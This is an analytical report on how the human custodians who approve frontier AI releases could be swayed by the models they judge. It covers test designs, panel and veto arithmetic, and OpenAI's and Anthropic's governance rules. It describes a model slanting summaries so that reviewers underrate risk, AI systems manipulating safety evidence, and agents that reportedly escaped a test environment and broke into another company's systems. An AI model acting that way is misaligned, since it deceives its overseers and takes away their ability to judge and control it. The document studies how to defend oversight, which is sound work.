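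Faking an entire release decision would be even harder, because the safety chief knows which models the company has trained. The company could instead plant errors in smaller pieces of work. For example, a tester could remove a serious result from a model-written summary of an old safety report, then check whether the chief finds it in the full report. This test has a clear right answer, whereas people may disagree about whether a company should release a model.

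A failed test shows that the decision-maker missed an error, but not why. They may have trusted the model too much, been tired, or always read carelessly. To separate these causes, the company could plant similar errors in summaries written by people and see whether the decision-maker catches more of them.

Planted errors may also make custodians more careful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates whether planted targets help people find real ones, which they tend to miss when those are rare. Greater care would be a benefit, but it would make custodians' ordinary vigilance harder to measure. More seriously, staff might dismiss a real warning as another test, so someone would need to be able to confirm quickly whether an alarming result was genuine.

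### Testing whether advice works equally well in both directions

A symmetry test checks whether a custodian accepts advice against release as readily as advice for it. A company could give the custodian a series of comparable cases, advising in half of them that the risk is lower than the custodian thought and in the rest that it is higher. If the custodian gives reassuring advice an average weight of 0.7 and alarming advice an average weight of 0.2, they need much less persuasion to release a model than to halt it. The test would also detect the opposite tendency.

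The advice has to be equally strong in both directions, and equal distances in percentage points can differ in strength. For a custodian who initially puts the chance of harm at 30%, advice of 10% and advice of 50% are both 20 points away, but moving to 10% divides the odds of harm by about 3.9, while moving to 50% multiplies them by only 2.3. To match the strength of 10% in odds, the advice in the other direction would have to be about 62%.

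Initial opinions can also make an unbiased group look biased. In the gunshot experiment, people who began with the autopsy changed 62.3% of their opinions after reading a background that suggested suicide, but only 26.4% after one that suggested homicide. They had already called far more of the deaths homicides from the photographs alone, so the homicide background had fewer opinions to change. The difference therefore doesn't show that they favored suicide as an explanation.

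People may also react differently to advice simply because it contradicts them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found this tendency in language models. When a model couldn't see its first answer, it changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal observer would after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. If custodians behaved similarly, one who initially favored release would overreact to alarming advice, whatever they thought of the system. The test therefore needs some cases where the custodian initially favors release and some where they initially oppose it.

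It can be reasonable to give some advice more weight than other advice. A company gains from a release, so a warning from its own staff or model goes against its interest and may deserve more weight than reassurance. The symmetry test works best if the custodian doesn't know who gave the advice.

### How many judgments a test needs

AI companies don't make enough release decisions to test for influence statistically. Suppose unexposed reviewers approve 50% of cases, and a company wants to know whether exposure to a model raises this to 70%. By the usual standards, it would accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of judgments it needs in each group is:

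[1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards, and 0.6 is the average of the two approval rates. A company making six release decisions a year would need more than 15 years to collect 93 judgments from exposed custodians, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. To detect a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, it would need nearly 390 judgments in each group.

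The company can test for a shift faster by having many people judge old or invented cases. Twenty reviewers who judge ten cases each produce 200 judgments, although these provide less information than 200 independent ones because each reviewer has consistent habits. Asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no also helps. If exposure moved estimates by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much reviewers normally differ), about 64 judgments in each group would be enough to detect it. But people may judge old cases differently when no real release depends on the answer.

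Such a test, like the experiments on AI persuasion, can show that a model's summaries lower a group's estimates of risk, but it can't show which members they affected. The company can still act on the result, for instance by withholding the summaries until everyone has recorded a judgment.

Conclusions about one person are much weaker. Suppose sound custodians miss one planted error in ten, and one custodian misses three in a test of ten. About 7% of sound custodians would do at least that badly by chance, so a company that tested 30 of them would expect about two such results. If compromise is rare, most of those who fail may be sound, as with screening for spies. Many more tests could show that a custodian habitually defers to the model, but not that the model changed a particular ruling.

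### What a custodian should do with the suspicion

Custodians may have to decide for themselves what to do about possible influence. Suppose the safety chief has approved the release but can still withdraw it. A colleague reports that in an experiment, people who read similar summaries rated risks lower than people who read the full reports. The chief looks at the worrying result again, and it still seems unimportant.

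Philosophers call the colleague's news higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well the chief has reasoned rather than how dangerous the model is. In one example from *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010), a doctor prescribes a treatment, and a nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. In another, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. Christensen thinks both people should become less confident, even if they reasoned correctly.

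In Adam Elga's version, a pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the pilot feeling it. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a principle that Elga proposed for disagreements between people. It holds that someone's confidence in an answer should match the chance they would have given themselves, before working through the problem, of getting it right in the circumstances they now know about. The pilot should therefore be 50% confident in the calculation. The pilot can't reason, "My calculation is correct, so I must be immune to hypoxia," because the calculation itself is in doubt.

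By this reasoning, the safety chief should set aside how convincing the approval feels and consider how such summaries affect people. If the summary had no effect, the chief's estimate of 1% stands. If it had the effect described in the first section, the estimate would have been 3% without it. The chief can average the two figures, weighting each by its probability. If the summary more likely than not had that effect, the average is above 2%, the example's threshold for halting. The chief can reach this conclusion without detecting any bias by introspection.

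Some philosophers think the pilot should keep the original conclusion, because the gauges still show enough fuel and the pilot's oxygen level has no effect on what is in the tank. Declan Smithies argues that an ideally rational person always knows what their evidence supports, so misleading evidence about their reasoning could not make it rational for them to doubt that reasoning. Thomas Kelly objects to a rule that requires people to ignore good evidence. If everyone who might be impaired has to disregard their reasoning, someone who calculated badly seems to end up as rational as someone who calculated perfectly.

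Maria Lasonen-Aarnio takes a third position, that the pilot can believe there is enough fuel while believing that the evidence probably doesn't support that belief. Sophie Horowitz replies that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count every calculation as correct and conclude that hypoxia had never affected them. A custodian could make the same mistake by treating all their past approvals as correct and concluding from this that the model had never influenced them.

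Smithies may be right about ideally rational people, but that is little help to a custodian who can't tell whether they reasoned well. The view is also about what to believe, and the safety chief, unlike the pilot, can let someone else decide. Christensen points out that learning about the drug gives a reason for doubt to the person who drank the coffee, but not to a friend working on the same puzzle who drank none. Similarly, a deputy who has read only the full report can rely on all of it. Handing over the decision means nobody has to ignore good evidence, so even a custodian who agreed with Smithies could accept it.

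### Whether anyone could disarm a custodian

If custodians had to doubt themselves whenever someone questioned their judgment, anyone who disliked a ruling could undermine the custodian who made it. The accusation would be hard to refute, as in Oppenheimer's case. A model could even raise the same doubt with every custodian it talked to.

Katia Vavova and Christensen offer a way to limit when people should doubt their own beliefs. People should doubt a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A broader rule, that people should doubt any belief they lack independent grounds for trusting, would undermine nearly every belief, since people have to use their own judgment to check their judgment. Under the narrower rule, "You talk to that model a lot" is not enough reason for doubt. Logs showing that the chief read only the summary, together with an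 experiment on similar summaries, would be enough. The accuser's motive doesn't matter if the logs are genuine.

A successful challenge should also send the decision to an unexposed reviewer rather than automatically give the accuser the result they want. The new reviewer might well agree with the first custodian. But if an executive could keep challenging reviewers until one approved the release, that would be like repeating a noisy safety test until a dangerous model passed. The company would have to limit the number of challenges or also count the earlier rulings.

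Even sincere self-doubt could make decisions worse. Conscientious custodians may step aside when they learn that a model could have influenced them, while overconfident ones dismiss the possibility and stay. Rules that decide who steps aside based on recorded exposure to the model, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

None of these tests works if everyone has been exposed to the model and it has processed all the evidence. Elga argues that people can't rationally come to doubt all their moral beliefs at once, because after setting them all aside they would have no basis for judging themselves unreliable. A safety team could be in a similar position if every result it had seen had passed through the model. It would have no good independent reason to think itself mistaken, but only because it had kept no evidence that could reveal a mistake. To avoid this, the company would have to keep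 some test results that the model had never handled, and some people who could interpret them without its help.

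## Panels, vetoes and rules fixed in advance

Tests rarely show which custodian's judgment has shifted, so a company also needs ways to make decisions without knowing whose judgment to trust. It can require several people to agree, or set rules before anyone knows which decision the rules will favor. These arrangements fail if the same influence reaches everyone involved, or if the people a rule restrains can rewrite it.

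### Two people and separate roles

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorized people to be present for any task in a "no-lone zone". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as preventing a lone person from mishandling or tampering with a weapon. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes a similar safeguard in missile silos, where the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

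The second person has to be able to catch mistakes. The U.S. Air Force requires both people to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. A second signature on a release decision can easily fall short of this. If the safety chief's deputy reads only the same four-page summary as the chief, the deputy has no way to detect what the chief missed.

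The Air Force allows an exception when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon, but a war-plan exercise does not count. An AI company would need a similarly narrow definition of an emergency, because a competitor's launch can feel like one.

Organ transplantation relies on separate roles. Under a model law from 1968, which every US state adopted in some form, the doctor who declares a patient dead may not take part in removing or transplanting the organs. Transplant surgeons have another patient waiting and organs that deteriorate quickly, which could affect how they read an ambiguous sign of life. The rule leaves that judgment to a doctor with no stake in the transplant, and it applies whether or not anyone suspects the surgeons of wrongdoing.

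By the same reasoning, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should not also be responsible for its launch date. In the invented case, the company should not have let the model that was the subject of the safety report also tell the safety chief what the report contained.

### What agreement among reviewers is worth

Suppose four reviewers must all approve a model before release, and each wrongly approves a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four approve it in 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 of cases, or 0.16%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one shared source sways all four toward approval. The figure becomes:

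0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.052

The panel now approves about 5.2% of dangerous models, 32 times as many as before, and nearly all of these errors come from the shared source. Adding reviewers does little to reduce them, as the table shows. Its last column assumes that each reviewer also objects to 10% of sound models, independently of the others.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Dangerous models approved if errors are independent | Dangerous models approved with a 5% chance of shared influence | Sound models blocked |
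|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 65% |

Better reviewers don't help much either. If each of the four wrongly approved only 10% of dangerous models, the panel would still approve 5.0% of them. Reducing the chance of shared influence from 5% to 1% would bring the figure down to about 1.2%.

An AI adviser that every reviewer uses could easily be the shared source. If all four ask the same model to summarize the safety report, any slant in its summaries reaches all of them, even if they never speak to each other. Using separate conversations doesn't fix this, because the same model answers each time. Using models from different developers would probably help, though developers often train on similar data with similar methods. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often this happens on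 real panels. The true figure could be much higher if the model under review wrote the summaries.

A company can keep much of the benefit of AI advice while losing little of the protection if two of the panel's four reviewers work without the model. With one such reviewer, the shared source sways only the other three, and the panel approves about 1.2% of dangerous models. With two, it approves 0.35%. Unaided reviewers may well miss more, but even if those two each wrongly approved 30% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the panel would approve only about 0.8%. This protection depends on the two reviewers really being unexposed, which they are not if the model also shaped the full report.

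Reviewers can also lead one another into the same mistakes. A confident chair who speaks first may sway the rest, so the company should collect written votes before the panel meets.

### What vetoes cost

If a release requires unanimous approval, any one reviewer can stop it. This suits a decision that nobody can reverse, because whoever wants a dangerous model released has to persuade every reviewer. But if four reviewers each wrongly object 10% of the time, independently of one another, the rule blocks 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of sound models. It also makes wrongful halts easier to cause, because a model that exaggerated a hazard would need to alarm only one reviewer.

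The company could require two objections to stop a release. The four reviewers would then block only about 5% of sound models. They would also approve a larger share of dangerous models, about 2.7% if their errors are independent and 7.6% with the 5% chance of shared influence.

Which rule is better depends partly on what proportion of the models that reach the panel are dangerous. If a wrongful release is 49 times as bad as a wrongful halt, as assumed earlier, then letting a single objection block a release has the lower expected loss only if more than about 19% of those models are dangerous. That is a high proportion.

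The calculation changes if an objection only delays the release while other people review the model. If the delay does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful halt, and the second review catches the danger, one objection should be enough to delay a release when more than about 2% of models are dangerous. A veto that forces a new review is therefore much easier to justify than a final one.

None of this helps if reviewers are afraid to object. Examiners at the New York Fed saw problems, but many feared contradicting a superior. A reviewer who single-handedly blocks a release has to face every colleague who worked on it.

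### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. Engineers add backups because even unreliable parts can make a reliable system if the parts fail independently. Guards may not fail independently, because they respond to one another.

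Sagan's first concern was common-mode error, in which an added component causes the whole system to fail. Every new guard is also another person who could steal nuclear material or let a thief in. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten is corrupt. Guards may also shirk, each assuming that someone else is watching. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

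The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 involved a common cause of failure and overconfidence in a backup. Joints in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, managers at the company that made the boosters dropped an objection to flying in the cold, arguing among other things that if the first seal did not seat, the second would. The cold stiffened both seals, and hot gas escaped past them.

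Replies to Sagan have mostly refined his argument. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not like independent machine parts, and added that the problem arises wherever organizations decide how many people to assign to a critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found that common-mode error could make the extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. *Redundancy and Reliability* gives shirking a larger role. In its mathematical model of a team whose members can rely on one another's effort, shirking alone can make a bigger team less reliable, depending on how much each member relaxes.

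In the example, one careful reviewer misses 20% of dangerous models. A panel of four whose errors are independent would do worse only if shirking led each member to miss more than about 67%. Sagan's point about corrupt guards also applies less when release requires a unanimous vote, because one reviewer cannot release a model alone the way a guard may be able to open a gate.

Overconfidence seems the greater danger at an AI company, despite the simulation. Executives may submit a riskier model because four people will check it, then treat four signatures as proof that it is safe. Staff may also try to avoid a slow panel, for example by describing a new model as a minor update.

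A company can reduce shirking by making each reviewer responsible for a particular part of the evidence, but fewer people then check each part.

### Thresholds and waiting periods

A threshold set before the results are known protects a decision in a different way, because nobody can adjust it to fit the answer they want. The phrase "within the expected range" meant little in the safety chief's summary unless the testers had written the range down before the test. If they had, the chief could have seen how close the result came to the limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar commitments by AI companies to halt development or deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready.

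Thresholds become outdated, though, and someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, saying they could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. Its staff would instead make a broader case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, to leave time for better testing. Both changes may have improved the assessments, but the first left more to the judgment of the staff making them.

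A cooling-off period delays a decision until an influence has had time to fade. Under a US consumer rule, people who buy something from a door-to-door seller can usually cancel within three business days. This helps because the seller has left, but a custodian who keeps using the model during the waiting period is still exposed to any influence it has. Even if the custodian stops using it, two weeks might be too short, since the shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had only partly faded after a month.

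In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei wants to limit how fast AI systems speed up their own development. The wait could also protect custodians' judgment if they used the time to examine the new model without its help.

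### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. The plan works because the sailors cannot hear the song and Odysseus cannot reach the knots. Custodians can likewise commit to rules before a persuasive model exists. But when a company writes its own policy, the people it restrains can usually release themselves from it.

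In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. The company promised to pause developing more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *TIME*. Under the new version, Anthropic still promised to delay, but in narrower circumstances, which the next section covers.

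The old promise had never been absolute. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this made all the commitments conditional in principle.

The company made the change mainly because of competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

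Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a reason for it that bears more directly on compromised judgment. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced a pause, which would have badly damaged the company with little visible benefit to the public. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. If he is right, the strict rule moved the pressure from the decision to pause to the finding that would trigger one, and so did not protect the custodians' judgment.

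Karnofsky also thought the required safeguards were out of reach, since protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers might have meant pausing for years. The evidence of danger was unclear. Anthropic had adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low, but nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused alone on such evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

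Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomed the company's honesty but said it had broken promises that people had relied on. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they were later tempted to abandon it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account.

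Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A published report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway may not draw the intense scrutiny that breaking a promise to pause would have. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments. On reflection they became more positive, because the new policy requires regular risk reports and they think it is better to admit constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow. But they note that the reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

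### When to bind and when to stay flexible

People who commit to a rule in advance assume that their judgment is better now than it will be later. This is plausible if a model may sway them in the meantime, but they will also have learned more by then. Karnofsky worries that the old policy's focus on preventing the theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security improvements that would have protected it against many other threats.

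He thinks commitments work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. The old policy did get many departments to cooperate on making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for certain dangerous uses. He believes that without a public goal, some teams would have made this a priority and others would not.

Flexible companies can also choose to pause. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its safeguards against misuse (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). By then, no promise to pause in all such cases was in force. But Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if investors punished it. *Anthropic's pause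 is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a hypothetical future delay that costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and a delay of some weeks may not qualify.

Under a flexible policy, custodians decide at the time, when they know most about the model but may also have used it most. A company can partly address this problem by committing to a procedure instead of an outcome. For example, it could fix how many reviewers must agree, how many must work without the model, and which test results the model may never handle. These rules would go out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous capabilities, and custodians could still approve a release that an old threshold would have blocked for no good reason. Williams and Freund similarly suggest requiring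 the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain level of capability.

Someone other than the custodians could also control changes to the rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A company could not rewrite that restriction on its own, but officials can be captured by the companies they regulate, and may use the same models themselves.

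Without such a law, a company could let stricter rules take effect at once but make weaker ones wait six months, so that nobody could relax a rule for the model already under review. Anthropic's policy currently lets the company publish a change as late as the day it takes effect. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put its protections under that standard into effect the same month. The company said such insiders did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. That may be correct, but under a six-month rule Anthropic would have had to meet the broader standard in the meantime or wait. The same rule would have kept the old pause commitment, and the pressure that Karnofsky described, in place until August 2026.

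## Who can release or halt a frontier model, and what protects their judgment

Very few people can stop the release of a frontier model, and most of them work for the company that built it or sit on one of its boards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that protect some of these people from financial temptation and a few rules that protect staff who object. No published rule at either company, or at Google DeepMind, requires anyone to check whether a model has influenced the people deciding about it.

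### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a release, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. A committee of directors can then stop the release. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit gave the committee this authority in September 2024. The committee kept it in October 2025, when the nonprofit turned the business it controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The state of California agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for promises set out in a memorandum from the California Attorney General (2025).

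The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. The company promised the committee a contractual right to approve what the company does on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. The committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This matters because thresholds miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The memorandum doesn't give the committee power to approve a model that the thresholds would block.

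On safety and security matters, the company's directors and the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Taken literally, this rule would also stop a director from sparing a model because shutting it down seemed cruel, unless the director could connect the model's welfare to the benefit of humanity.

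The rule restricts which reasons directors may act on, but nobody can inspect their reasons. The safety chief in the hypothetical case could truthfully swear to have considered only whether the model was safe. A ban on weighing profits helps against a director who knowingly trades safety for money, but not against one whose estimate of the danger has shifted.

Rules about who may serve are easier to enforce. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. That wording could cover heavy reliance on a model, though boards normally apply such tests to business and family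 ties. The company's board decides which of its members are independent, just as Justice Benjamin decided whether he could be impartial in the *Caperton* case.

The nonprofit also has a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticized the restructuring. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion. The committee may not weigh that loss, but its members will know about it.

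The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the board regularly gets. An overseer needs this access, but the chair will also get to know the people who want the release, as a bank examiner gets to know the bank's staff. Directors who serve on both boards take annual training on their duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer gives part of it.

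The memorandum has no rule about OpenAI's models influencing the committee. It mentions the models in a promise that the company will give the nonprofit the staff, technology and AI models it reasonably needs.

### The first year under the memorandum

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated the company compliant on five, presumably compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

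One of the three possible breaches is of the duty to consider only the mission. The critics point to incidents such as one OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Such incidents are weak evidence of a breach, because directors who cared only about the mission could still have misjudged the risk. The critics also do not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

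Their case about independence is stronger. The board is independent in a narrow sense, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director who works for the company. But most directors have business ties to OpenAI or hold interests in the industry. Two who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are important enough customers to appear on OpenAI's website. If a director's company relies on OpenAI's models, halting one could disrupt its work, which gives the director a reason of their own to keep the models available, even though customers don't want a dangerous model any more than anyone else does.

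The third concern is the committee's resources. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. A part-time director with a 300-page report and no staff has a strong reason to ask a model for a summary. The critics want OpenAI to disclose what it has given the committee, including access to its technology. More access would save the directors time but also expose them to the model they are judging, so they need people who can read the test results without using it.

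Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back. The reasons for the delays are not public.

As of September, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The company had not revised the framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European Union rules. California can fine the company for breaking it. According to the critics, the new document omits several of the Preparedness Framework's promises, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. It also allows OpenAI to seek outside input but does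 not require it, whereas the Preparedness Framework provides for tests by third parties.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that it would add safeguards and update the Preparedness Framework, and that the committee would oversee its investigation. As of September, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, an appointment due by late October.

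### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives most of the authority to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any deployment or development that depends on it. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below.

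The board and the Trust must give their own approval in one situation, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other developers' models already pose so much danger that Anthropic's would add little. Requiring more approvals here is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument attractive. But the policy doesn't assign anyone else to judge how heavily a decision relies on it, so that judgment presumably falls to the two people whose authority the extra approvals would limit.

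Anthropic applies its strictest conflict-of-interest rules to the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who cannot halt a model. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. The policy has no similar rule for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. A ban on owning shares would be hard to apply to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he is one of the company's founders.

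The policy does more about social pressure. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice if the public version misled readers. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These rules protect people who might challenge a ruling more than they help the two people who make it, who face colleagues, customers and investors waiting for the release.

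Since dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

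Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic expects it will often lack. They apply only when that evidence is clear or strong, so the company may proceed when in doubt. Security clearance assessors, by contrast, resolve doubt in favor of caution. Anthropic adds, however, that it may pause in other circumstances.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are the people at the company best protected from financial influence. According to Anthropic, they own no shares, receive no part of its profits and are paid only for their time. They choose new members after consulting the company. The Trust can appoint directors to Anthropic's board through a special class of stock. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

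The Trust may be less powerful than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public and concluded that the founders, who hold a special class of shares, can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Anthropic designed the Trust for five members with backgrounds that included AI safety. It now has four, whose experience covers global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The newest is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

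A trustee with a career elsewhere probably uses Claude less than Anthropic's staff do, so the trustees may be among the least exposed people involved. But they know less about AI, so they depend more on briefings from the company. If Claude helped write the Risk Report behind a briefing, a slant in the report could reach a trustee who had never used the model.

### Anthropic's warning about manipulated evidence

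Anthropic comes closest to addressing this problem in its recommendations for the whole industry. It warns that AI systems could manipulate the evidence companies use to assess the systems' safety. Once models can do most AI research, they may also produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic says developers should then examine carefully whether the models have made key evidence unreliable, and apply very high standards of proof. It also recommends controls that even a chief executive could not bypass, whereas the US nuclear reliability program exempts the president.

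Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own. They also cover only a sound judge who receives bad evidence and an insider who deliberately misuses a model, not a custodian whose judgment has shifted after a year of accurate-looking summaries.

Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by people and models. If the logs covered how the two decision-makers used Claude, they could show whether either had read Claude's summary of a Risk Report before the report itself. The policy does not require anyone to look for this. If Claude is the model in question, a person should do the checking.

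### External review by METR

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The company itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so a custodian who had come to underestimate the model could remove the outside check without meaning to. The Trust can request a review even when none is required, which is a useful safeguard.

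The review can also come too late to affect a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide before the board gets the report. Outside reviewers receive it up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments can appear 37 days after the board gets the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board does, and may later require this.

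METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For a 2025 review, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). The following year, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but identified some places where more analysis would have helped.

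METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument, in its Risk Report of February 2026, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the vague answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

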